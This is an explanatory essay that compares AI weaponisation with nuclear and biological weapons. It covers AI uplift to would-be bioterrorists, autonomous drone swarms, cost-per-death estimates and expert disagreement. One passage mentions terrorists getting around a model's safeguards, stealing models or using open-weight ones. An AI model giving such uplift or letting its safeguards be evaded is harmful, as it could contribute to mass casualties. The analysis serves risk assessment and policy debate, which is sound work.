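# AI as a weapon in the hands of bad actors: how the danger compares with biological weapons and nuclear arsenals

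## What is being compared: AI weapons, biological weapons and nuclear arsenals

AI weaponisation is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. People who worry about it often compare it with nuclear weapons, which nine states possess, and with biological weapons, which are used to spread disease. Either of those could kill millions. Whether AI belongs in the same category is disputed, partly because it is a different kind of thing. A warhead is an object that analysts can count and whose explosive power is known, whereas AI is software. Even the most capable model cannot hurt anyone if it has no outside connection and nobody reads its output.

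### How AI could kill people

AI can cause deaths only through something else, mainly by advising a person, acting on computer networks, or directing machines such as drones.

When an AI model gives advice, the harm comes from what the person then makes or does. Someone who wants to release a pathogen might ask a model for help with planning or laboratory work. The answers might improve that person's odds, or keep an amateur going who would otherwise have given up. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks the route into a chain that runs from a model with the relevant capability, through the release of an agent, to mass injury and death. The capability alone is harmless and may be valuable, since medical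 research uses the same knowledge. A person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a release, and much of the argument about AI and biology concerns how many of those obstacles good advice removes.

An AI system can write the code for a cyberattack or break into a computer network itself. Any deaths would come indirectly, through whatever the computers control, such as a hospital, a power grid or, in the extreme case, nuclear forces. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, cites AI companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

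AI can kill most directly through machines it controls. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. According to a chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke on military AI and global catastrophe, AI reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half between the operator's command and the gun's response. A person still chose the victim, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone swarm is a large number of drones that coordinate towards a shared aim.

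The routes can also be combined. Maas and colleagues discuss proposals for drones that would carry chemical or biological agents. The number of deaths from such drones would depend mostly on the agent.

This comparison covers only harm that people intend. An AI system that acts against its makers' wishes is a separate problem, which Bengio and colleagues classify as a malfunction rather than malicious use. "Bad actors" are individuals, groups or governments who intend mass harm to civilians. Terrorist organisations and lone attackers are "non-state actors".

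### What counts as mass destruction

The usual meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) dates from 1948, when a United Nations body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, wanted to specify which weapons lay outside its remit. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) reports that the Commission's list included atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The term still customarily means a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, which is understood to be capable of killing very many people in one use.

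Governments argued for years over whether to ban new types of WMD in advance. The Soviet Union pressed for such a treaty from 1975 and suggested candidates such as infrasound weapons that damage internal organs. Western governments preferred to deal with new weapons as they arose, through agreements with a definite scope, and thought some of the candidates fell into existing categories anyway. Much of what people fear from AI also fits existing categories. A pathogen made with a model's help, for example, is a biological weapon. The drone swarm is a better candidate for a new type of WMD, but whether it qualifies depends on how many people one swarm could kill.

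But the label is a poor guide to scale. Radiological weapons are on the 1948 list, yet Zaleski notes that in 1970 the disarmament conference in Geneva endorsed the view that radiological warfare did not seem to have much practical significance. Researchers who study the largest disasters count deaths instead, though they disagree about the threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, hold that a disaster with 10,000 deaths is too small to be a global catastrophe and that one with ten million deaths, or ten trillion dollars of economic loss, is large enough. They deliberately leave the threshold between those figures vague. Maas and colleagues set it at one million deaths, occurring over a period of minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world.

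The choice of threshold would hardly matter for an asteroid strike, because the death toll would exceed any of them. Maas and colleagues needed a definite number because military AI raises cases with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, near the threshold. If autonomous weapons killed three million people on three continents, that would be a global catastrophe by the one-million standard and an undecided case for Bostrom and Cirkovic. An attack that killed 300,000 people in a single city would meet neither standard, although it would kill more people than both atomic bombs of 1945 together. So two people can agree on every fact about drones and still disagree about whether drones could cause a global catastrophe. From here on, "global catastrophe" has the one-million sense, because that lower threshold separates the cases in dispute.

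### The nuclear yardstick

The bombs the United States dropped in August 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, according to Maas and colleagues. Those bombs were crude, and specialists now describe weapons of similar power as low-yield. Some later thermonuclear bombs were thousands of times as destructive.

Cold War planners expected far more deaths. Maas and colleagues collect several of their projections. In a 1955 plan, the US Strategic Air Command projected 60 million deaths in the Soviet Union. The American war plan of 1962, which would have used the entire arsenal, would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later recalled projections that a US first strike would kill up to 600 million people, about a fifth of the world's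 population at the time, including deaths from fallout in neutral and even allied neighbouring countries.

None of those figures included the effects on climate. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues began to publicise the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and cools the ground below, causing harvests to fail even in countries that were not bombed. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas, under one per cent of today's warheads, would make enough smoke to cripple world agriculture. Another estimate is that maize and wheat production in the United States and China would fall by 20 to 40 per cent in the first five years, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. That is not an estimate of deaths. Other scientists dispute the models, which cannot be checked against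 a real case because no war of this kind has happened.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. Russia had 5,420 warheads and the United States 5,042, followed by China with 620; North Korea had the fewest, with 60 (SIPRI, 2026). The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads; the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in a year. Less information is now available for these estimates, because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their long-range forces, expired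 in February 2026 without a replacement.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence is the usual explanation, or at least part of it. Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. If a state keeps missiles on submarines that an attacker could not find, the attacker has to expect the destruction of its own cities, which no gain would justify. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a "second strike". A state without it, whose missiles all stand in known and unprotected places, invites an attack that would destroy them, and in a crisis it has reason to fire before it loses them. Kristensen and Korda think that China has begun to put a small number of warheads on operational missiles, and that this step, along with an early-warning system still in development, is apparently meant to strengthen its second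 strike.

Some experts question nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought each other in 2025, and Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, said in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that such events challenge the logic of deterrence. One could answer that the fighting stayed below the nuclear level. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial for the Arms Control Association, calls deterrence "already uncertain and unsustainable". Deterrence also depends on an attacker who has something to lose and whom the victim can identify, and AI weapons may not meet these conditions.

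### The biological yardstick

The large death tolls from disease come from natural outbreaks. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic among historical disasters that killed more than ten million people. A common estimate for the influenza is about 50 million deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19. A contagious pathogen copies itself in the people it infects, so a small release can kill a very large number of people. Bombs and drones don't multiply this way, so an attacker generally needs more of them, or bigger ones, to kill twice as many people.

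Deliberate attacks have killed very few people by comparison. Letters containing anthrax spores, mailed in the United States in 2001, killed five people. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one. The major exception was a state campaign in which Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

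The gap between five deaths and 50 million may mean that mass killing by disease is very hard to do deliberately, or that hardly anyone has seriously tried it with an agent that spreads easily from person to person. Neither anthrax nor salmonella in a salad bar spreads that easily between people. The record is too thin to show which explanation is right, and almost all of it dates from before AI could give anyone advice.

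### Expected deaths a year

An arsenal that might one day kill hundreds of millions and a poison that has killed five people are hard to put on one scale. The standard way to do it is to weight harm by probability. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, gives the general definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. For weapons it helps to split the probability into parts:

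**expected deaths a year = capable actors × yearly chance that each tries × chance of success × deaths if it succeeds**

"Capable" means able to make a real attempt, even one that is unlikely to succeed. The last term is an average because successful attacks differ in size. Two invented threats show how the multiplication works.

| Invented threat | Capable actors | Yearly chance that each tries | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
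|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and huge | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Frequent and smaller | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The two threats have equal scores but cause harm in very different patterns. The rare threat produces, on average, one attempt a century and one success every thousand years, so there is about a 90% chance that a given century passes without any deaths from it. A success kills ten million people at once. The frequent threat succeeds ten times a year and kills about a thousand people each time, or about a million a century, but no single attack comes near the threshold for a global catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the average death toll should fear the two equally, but anyone who thinks ten million deaths at once would also damage governments, trade and food supplies should fear the rare one more. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that for many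 kinds of disaster, much of the harm comes from such effects on social order.

AI could change any of the four factors. Good advice from a model might increase the number of capable actors and their chance of success, and cheap autonomous weapons might increase the deaths from each success. Deterrence affects the chance that an actor tries, and defences affect the chance that the attempt works. Because the factors multiply, a hundredfold rise in the number of capable actors would mean a hundredfold rise in expected deaths if the other factors stayed the same. They probably would not, because people who become capable only with a model's help are likely to be less skilled than those who managed without it, so their chance of success should be lower. Governments also have more means than terrorist cells, and usually more to lose, so it is safer to calculate expected deaths separately for each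 kind of actor and weapon and then add the results.

There are no good numbers for most of these terms. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that there was no rigorous scientific way to assign a probability to a serious biological attack by terrorists within the following decade, though people have published probabilities for such events. Even with poor numbers, the formula can show where people disagree. Two people whose totals differ a thousandfold may agree about how often actors try, how often they succeed and how many people die. Their totals may differ only because one expects a few dozen capable actors and the other expects tens of thousands.

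## Three views of how serious the danger is

Writers on AI as a weapon disagree about what would cause the deaths. Some expect AI-directed machines to cause them, and regard these machines as a new weapon of mass destruction. Others worry more about pathogens and nuclear warheads, because AI could help more people obtain pathogens and make nuclear war more likely. Sceptics think both groups overrate the danger, since killing on that scale takes a state's resources and states have reasons to hold back. Several authors hold parts of more than one position, so it helps to break each argument into premises and identify who accepts each one.

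### AI-directed machines as a new weapon of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of the argument that AI is a new kind of weapon in *Robots in war* (2016). He calls a weapon scalable if people can do more harm simply by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable, because a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them. An army of that size needs supplies, medical care and an arms industry, which in practice requires a state. He argues that only a few people would be needed to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

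Soldiers also limit what a commander can do, because they can refuse orders. Russell points out that nobody can bribe an autonomous weapon or beg it for mercy. Scalability would therefore increase two of the factors in expected deaths at once. More groups could carry out mass killings, since they would no longer have to recruit an army, and each successful attack could kill more people.

In a longer account from 2022, Russell describes the endpoint as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He thinks the label plainly applies if someone can type a command and kill a million people. By "selective" he means that a swarm could pick out, for example, every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one religion. Unlike a nuclear strike, the attack would leave no radioactive crater, and the buildings would survive. He thinks a more important difference is that a conflict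 fought with autonomous weapons could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing a recognisable line, whereas everybody would notice the first use of a nuclear weapon.

He means small machines built to kill people. He would prefer a total ban on autonomous weapons, but he thinks banning only the small ones could eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction, even if the major powers kept building autonomous tanks and submarines.

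The roboticist Ron Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths in war. Russell answers that this assumes people would use them in the same places and against the same targets as they now use soldiers, which he compares to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. Arkin's view also assumes that users want to spare civilians, which bad actors by definition do not.

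To show diplomats and the public what he meant, Russell worked with film-makers on *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film partly funded by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In one storyline, an arms manufacturer's chief executive demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an audience and promotes it for selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use the machines against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. Russell recalls that many of his fellow AI researchers thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador to the United Nations talks where the film premiered complained that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The film is not evidence that they are feasible, and Russell bases his own case on the component technologies, all of which he says existed by 2015.

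Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms and WMD terrorism, uses the same label for different reasons. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. One of his two reasons is that a large enough swarm could pass any casualty threshold for mass destruction. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and he says that 2,018 drones with bombs could certainly cause mass casualties.

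His other reason is that a swarm cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. An enemy soldier in uniform is a legitimate target unless he is wounded, and even then he may be one if he aims a weapon. As a swarm grows, people lose the ability to check such decisions. Kallenborn thought that a machine might need near-human intelligence to make them, and that this was unlikely soon. AI has improved greatly since he wrote, and better software would weaken this argument but not his argument from scale. It would also bring swarms closer to what Russell fears, because a machine that can distinguish between people can be instructed to kill only certain people.

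Kallenborn cautions that the harm from a swarm would depend heavily on the defences, and that states might hang nets everywhere if swarms became common. His thresholds for a WMD are low, at a thousand or two thousand casualties. Maas and colleagues quote him as saying that swarms could match the atomic bombs of 1945 but probably not most major nuclear weapons. A swarm could therefore be a WMD in his sense and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. He wants swarms classified as WMD partly because the treaties that restrict WMD on the seabed and in outer space would then cover them.

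Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, judges that the technology for indiscriminate autonomous attacks on civilians exists or very nearly exists, and that ethics and the military's other priorities have held it back more than engineering has. Human pilots still fly most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, but he doesn't think this shows that autonomous killing machines are a long way off. A battlefield drone has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle, and a drone meant to kill civilians indiscriminately needs none of these abilities. Russell similarly argues that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, while a self-driving car must not make mistakes.

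Choussat expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first but gain little from them, since both already have nuclear weapons. A rogue state that wants to frighten a superpower would gain much more. He argues that chemical weapons cause great fear but too little destruction to protect their owner from a fierce response. A pathogen might kill the people who released it, and it would not take effect immediately. A drone swarm could besiege a single city and remain there, keeping survivors from food and medical help, and he expects the aftermath to be worse than the attack.

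This last argument is more about how widely swarms would spread than how often anyone would use them, because a state that buys a weapon as a deterrent hopes not to use it. He also thinks terrorists might build large numbers of drones, or get them by smuggling or from a friendly state.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. A weapon that needs no operator lets a few people do what once took an army.
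2. Killing civilians at random demands less of a machine than fighting soldiers does, and the technology for it exists or nearly exists.
3. The machines will be cheap and will use ordinary parts, so governments will not be able to confine them to responsible states.
4. No city can protect all of its people against them.

Therefore AI-directed machines are a new weapon of mass destruction, and rogue states and perhaps terrorists will be able to use them.

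Choussat comes closest to holding this view in full. He expects cheap swarms of thousands or even millions of drones to be available to everyone eventually, and thinks it matters little whether that takes 5, 10 or 15 years. Russell holds that a few people could replace an army and that the weapons would spread to terrorists, but his argument does not require every defence to fail. Kallenborn leaves open whether swarms would overcome defences.

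### AI as a multiplier of existing weapons

Other authors look at the same technology and worry mainly about what it does to weapons that people already have, or already know to be possible. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Nuclear and biological weapons can kill millions of people, and AI-directed machines are unlikely to match them soon.
2. The world has avoided the worst partly because the people who would release a pathogen have lacked the skill, and partly because states have kept their nuclear weapons under careful control.
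3. AI gives the missing skill to people who lack it, and it can upset the control of nuclear weapons.
4. Once a pathogen is spreading or missiles are flying, there is little time for defence.

Therefore the gravest danger from AI weaponisation lies in the older weapons that it makes easier to obtain or likelier to be fired.

Maas and colleagues argue that drone swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They doubt that any terrorist group could mount an attack on a global scale, or prepare one unnoticed. States could build more drones, but they already have access to weapons that are at least as destructive, so Maas and colleagues expect swarms to complement nuclear deterrents rather than replace them. They also think that manufacturers produce too few drones able to kill at a useful range. Their evidence for this is dated, since it includes a 2019 forecast of military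 drone purchases, which predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine. They accept that swarms could kill a very large number of people in a city, and they leave open two cases that might be worse: drones that deliver other weapons of mass destruction, and the use of autonomous weapons for genocide within a country.

Maas and colleagues judge the combination of AI and nuclear weapons to be considerably more dangerous. A state might use AI to track a rival's missile submarines and come to believe that a first strike would succeed. A third party might use AI to attack a nuclear-armed state's computers or mislead its leaders, hoping to start a war between two others. They call this "catalytic" escalation. They also discuss accidental wars set off by a false alarm or a fault in an automated system. Such wars could kill just as many people, but nobody would have intended them, so only part of the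 nuclear danger comes from bad actors.

The argument about intent is most developed for biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague, he writes, is probably highly trained, disciplined and well employed, with a lot to lose, while the typical lone attacker has none of those qualities. He names as exceptions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent letter bombs for years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Neither used a contagious pathogen, and he thinks that was beyond their abilities. He fears that AI will give people with the motive the ability they lack, by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months,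 much as technical support guides someone through a computer problem.

Some invented numbers show why this could matter so much. Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and that one in 100,000 has the skill to make a serious attempt with a pathogen. If the two traits were unrelated, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 people with the motive and, on average, 0.08 people with both, so most likely nobody. Amodei suspects that the traits tend to exclude each other, which would make the figure even lower. Suppose that AI then raises the share of people with enough skill to one in a hundred. If motive and skill are still unrelated, the expected number of people with both rises to 80, even though the number with the motive is still 8,000.

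Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that not all eighty people who could attempt an attack would do so. A disturbed person may not have the patience for months of work. Pathogens can infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims, and may not appeal to people with military fantasies. He answers that these are flimsy protections, because motives change and some terrorists will put great time and effort into an attack, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over several years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of an attack that kills millions.

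He is also pessimistic about defence, because a contagious disease can spread faster than anyone can organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also puts biology at the top of its list. Its *Catastrophic AI misuse* adds the possibility, which the other authors discuss less, that AI could speed up science so much that people invent weapons nobody has yet thought of. Physicists worked out the theory of nuclear weapons only twelve years before the United States dropped them on Japan. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a new weapon could arrive before any treaty or defence against it. The organisation thinks that even the most damaging cyberattacks would come nowhere near causing human extinction by themselves, and that they are dangerous mainly because they might let someone launch nuclear weapons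 or steal the information needed for a biological one. Amodei likewise thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people.

80,000 Hours thinks large companies and the governments of countries such as the United States and China are more likely than terrorists to control the strongest AI systems, including any that can design new weapons. But a terrorist group might get around a model's safeguards, steal the model, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

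None of these authors makes the whole argument as stated above. Maas and colleagues make the case about drones and nuclear weapons, but they do not argue that AI will help amateurs make pathogens. Amodei does argue this, but he also fears that a state with very powerful AI could field millions or billions of armed drones as an unbeatable army. He says he worries more about large actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. His view of drones controlled by governments is therefore closer to Choussat's than to that of Maas and colleagues.

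### A smaller danger than nuclear and biological weapons

A sceptic who thinks AI weapons are less dangerous than the older kinds can argue as follows:

1. AI kills people only if someone sets it to kill and gives it machines, materials or access to networks.
2. Doing that on the scale of mass death takes the resources of a state.
3. A state has cities and a government to lose, so the threat of retaliation can deter it.
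4. Even leaders who murdered on an enormous scale have held back from using some of the worst weapons they had.
5. A state that went ahead anyway would kill fewer people with AI-directed machines than it could with nuclear weapons or a contagious pathogen.

Therefore AI weaponisation is a smaller danger than nuclear and biological weapons.

The sceptic's argument relies on several barriers combined, so no single one has to be perfect as long as they don't all fail together. If mass killing takes a state, the number of capable actors falls from possibly thousands to perhaps a few dozen, because there are only about two hundred states and far fewer have the industry to build a very large swarm. Deterrence and restraint then make it less likely that any of them will try, and the limited power of the machines caps the deaths if one does.

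The conclusion does not follow without the final premise. Deterrence and restraint apply to nuclear weapons too, so they cannot by themselves make AI weapons the lesser danger. The most obvious other difference is the number of deaths per attack. Maas and colleagues support the comparison with thermonuclear weapons, and Kallenborn's remark about the bombs of 1945 also supports it.

*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, takes up Wiener's view that the danger of a machine comes from what people make of it. Almost everybody in the debate could accept that premise. Pinker thinks that stories of AI tyrants project the psychology of aggressive men onto intelligence, and that intelligence brings no desire to dominate. This is a reason not to fear that software will decide on its own to kill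 people, but it doesn't lessen the danger from people who want to kill and have the software, which is what worries Russell and Amodei.

More people partly support the claim that mass killing takes a state than fully support it. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues on his blog The Technium that no lone genius could destroy humanity, because that kind of power takes cooperation. He says the mad scientist of fiction could not even keep all his own inventions running. He also proposes that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago, a claim that would be refuted if one person successfully released a contagious pathogen. Even if Kelly is right about cooperation, a state may not be necessary, since members of a company or a well-organised cult can cooperate too.

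Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dismissed Russell's film as science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he rejects the assumptions behind the plot, among them that no effective defences exist and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Although he doubts attacks on that scale, early in 2018 he predicted more drone attacks of the kind that non-state groups had just carried out in Syria and the Red Sea.

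Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, offer the most developed sceptical case about biology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online. They argue that existing defences, such as limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment, would work just as well against an attacker who had used AI. In the institute's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that information alone does not supply materials, specialised equipment or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey.

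Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders of computer networks at least as much as attackers. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders ended up benefiting from these tools, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rougher than this suggests, since teenagers could at one point take down major websites.

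Their conclusion is much milder than the sceptical one above. In the 2025 essay they set military AI aside, but call it an area of concern. They don't suggest that only a state could kill with AI, and they don't argue from deterrence or the restraint of leaders. They concede that AI is in one respect harder to control than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They also want governments to invest much more in protection against misuse, which suggests they don't think the danger is small.

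Some writers also credit deterrence and restraint with preventing attacks, but mostly when discussing other weapons. 80,000 Hours partly credits international norms for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, and Maas and colleagues describe a "nuclear taboo" that may not last. Neither source applies this to AI-directed machines. The usual example of an extreme leader who held back is Hitler, whose forces had nerve agents but never used them in battle, although his regime murdered millions by other means, including poison gas. Amodei considers the nuclear deterrent as a reason for calm about drone armies, but says he would not rely on it.

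No author seems to have published a defence of the whole sceptical argument. Its parts come from people writing about different threats, and some of them would reject the conclusion. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, also rejects the comparison between AI and sudden nuclear attack, but its reason is that AI disrupts societies slowly and unpredictably, more as a nuclear winter would. That objection is more about the kind of harm than its size.

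### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how to classify the harm. If a terrorist uses a language model to help make a pathogen and a million people die, Amodei would count the deaths as a result of AI misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call them a failure of biosecurity. The most useful figure is the number of deaths that AI adds. Suppose that biological attacks would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year without AI and 3,000 with it. AI is then responsible for 2,000 deaths a year, however the risk is classified. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that figure and still be right that the best defence is to control materials and equipment.

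They and Amodei contradict each other on the size of the difference, which is a factual matter. Amodei says that web searches never supplied all the necessary information, least of all the practical know-how. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. A model could supply much of the know-how if it is mostly the advice an expert would give when something goes wrong, but much less if it is mostly manual skill. Access to materials also matters, and Amodei points out that no US federal rule required companies that make DNA to order to check their orders for pathogens.

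The dispute over drones is about how many someone could build and how many would get past defences. In interviews with Breaking Defense (2019), Russell named mass production as the remaining barrier, and Scharre expected spending on countermeasures to rise with the threat. Both could be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether drone production or countermeasures grow faster, and on whether defences that protect an army base can also protect a city.

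Whether a small group would need a state's help depends partly on what AI can do. Kelly assumes that a would-be mass killer needs many willing colleagues, who are hard to find. Russell thinks autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, and Amodei thinks a capable model removes the need for scientists. Someone would still have to make or buy the hardware. If that takes factories and thousands of workers, a version of Kelly's argument holds, because it is difficult to keep so many people from noticing what they are making.

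Deterrence depends on how much attackers have to lose and how hard they are to identify, and the attackers in these scenarios differ in both. The attackers in *Slaughterbots* were never identified. Choussat's rogue states have capitals and armies to lose, and they would want others to know about their swarms, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Amodei's lone attacker may expect to die. A sceptic who expects deterrence to work could be right about the states and wrong about the lone attacker, and the overall danger would then depend on how much harm the lone attacker could do.

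It also matters why extreme leaders held back. If they held back only because they feared retaliation, a sceptic who counts restraint and deterrence as separate protections is counting deterrence twice. If they had other reasons, such as disgust or doubts about whether the weapon would help them, restraint might protect people even where deterrence fails. But those reasons might not apply to a weapon that can kill ten people as easily as a hundred thousand, with no obvious point at which its user has to decide to commit an atrocity.

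## How many people AI-guided drones could kill

Russell's claim that autonomous weapons are scalable depends partly on their price. If money can replace an army, it matters whether killing 100,000 people costs $40 million or $40 billion. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, estimated the cost about three years after *Slaughterbots* came out. The war in Ukraine has since produced evidence on most of his assumptions.

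### The price of 100,000 deaths

In an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre imagined a small autonomous drone that could kill one person and that factories could make for $100. He assumed that half of the drones would succeed and doubled the cost to cover delivery, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues repeat the calculation but describe the result as 100,000 "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded, although Aguirre counted only deaths.

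Written as a formula, his calculation is:

**cost = deaths × price of a drone × delivery factor ÷ (share that arrive × deaths per arrival)**

A drone "arrives" if it reaches a person and works. With Aguirre's numbers, the cost is 100,000 × $100 × 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1), or $40 million.

Aguirre's figure of $400 per death is similar to the cost per death of a nuclear warhead. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, which would come to between $180 and $530 per death if it killed 100,000 people. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the weapon, which runs to billions of dollars for nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so", and that they could still compete because they may depend less on tightly controlled materials.

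Aguirre's assumptions favor the attacker. If instead a drone costs $500 and only a quarter arrive, each death costs $4,000, after doubling the cost to cover delivery as Aguirre did. At that rate, 100,000 deaths cost $400 million, roughly 8 to 22 times the price of the North Korean warhead, and a million deaths cost $4 billion. The table adds some cases less favorable to the attacker, with the same doubling in every row.

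| Price of a drone | Share that arrive | Deaths per arrival | Drones for a million deaths | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Cost of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% | 1 | 2 million | $40 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 25% | 1 | 4 million | $400 million | $4 billion |
| $500 | 5% | 1 | 20 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| $500 | 25% | 0.15 | 27 million | $2.7 billion | $27 billion |
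| $1,000 | 5% | 0.15 | 133 million | $27 billion | $267 billion |

The figure of 0.15 deaths per drone that arrives comes from Ukraine, where deaths made up about 15 per cent of civilian casualties from short-range drones in October 2026. It is a rough proxy, because one drone can hurt several people or nobody, and an attacker who cared only about killing might kill more people per drone.

Because the inputs multiply, doubling the price of a drone has the same effect on the cost per death as halving the share of drones that arrive. The share that arrive probably matters most, because it could vary most. It could be well over half in a city with no defences and a few per cent in a city with good ones, while plausible prices run from $100 to perhaps $1,000. Improving an already good defence also matters more than it seems to. Stopping 95 per cent of drones instead of 75 per cent means a fifth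 as many arrive, which makes each death five times as expensive.

The formula is also based on a constant cost per death, which is unlikely. People would hide once an attack began, so later drones would find fewer of them outdoors. On the other hand, the formula leaves out deaths from hunger and untreated injuries in the kind of siege Choussat describes.

### What drones cost and how many there are

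The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. They developed from the racing drones that hobbyists flew before the war. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that a typical one costs less than $500 to assemble. Equipment that lets a drone follow a target on its own adds a few hundred dollars, and Choussat prices one such module at about $500. A drone that can finish an attack without its pilot therefore costs closer to $1,000 than to $100, so Aguirre's price is still a forecast.

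Drone production has grown quickly. At the end of 2023, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced a plan to make about a million drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he was claiming ten million a year and aiming for twenty million. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна, 2026) reports that Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make eight or nine million FPV drones in 2026, not counting other types. The same article cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones.

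Both countries also make larger drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's order for 2026 at more than 100,000 and believes Russia hopes to exhaust Ukraine's air defences with them, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and wanted to reach 1,000.

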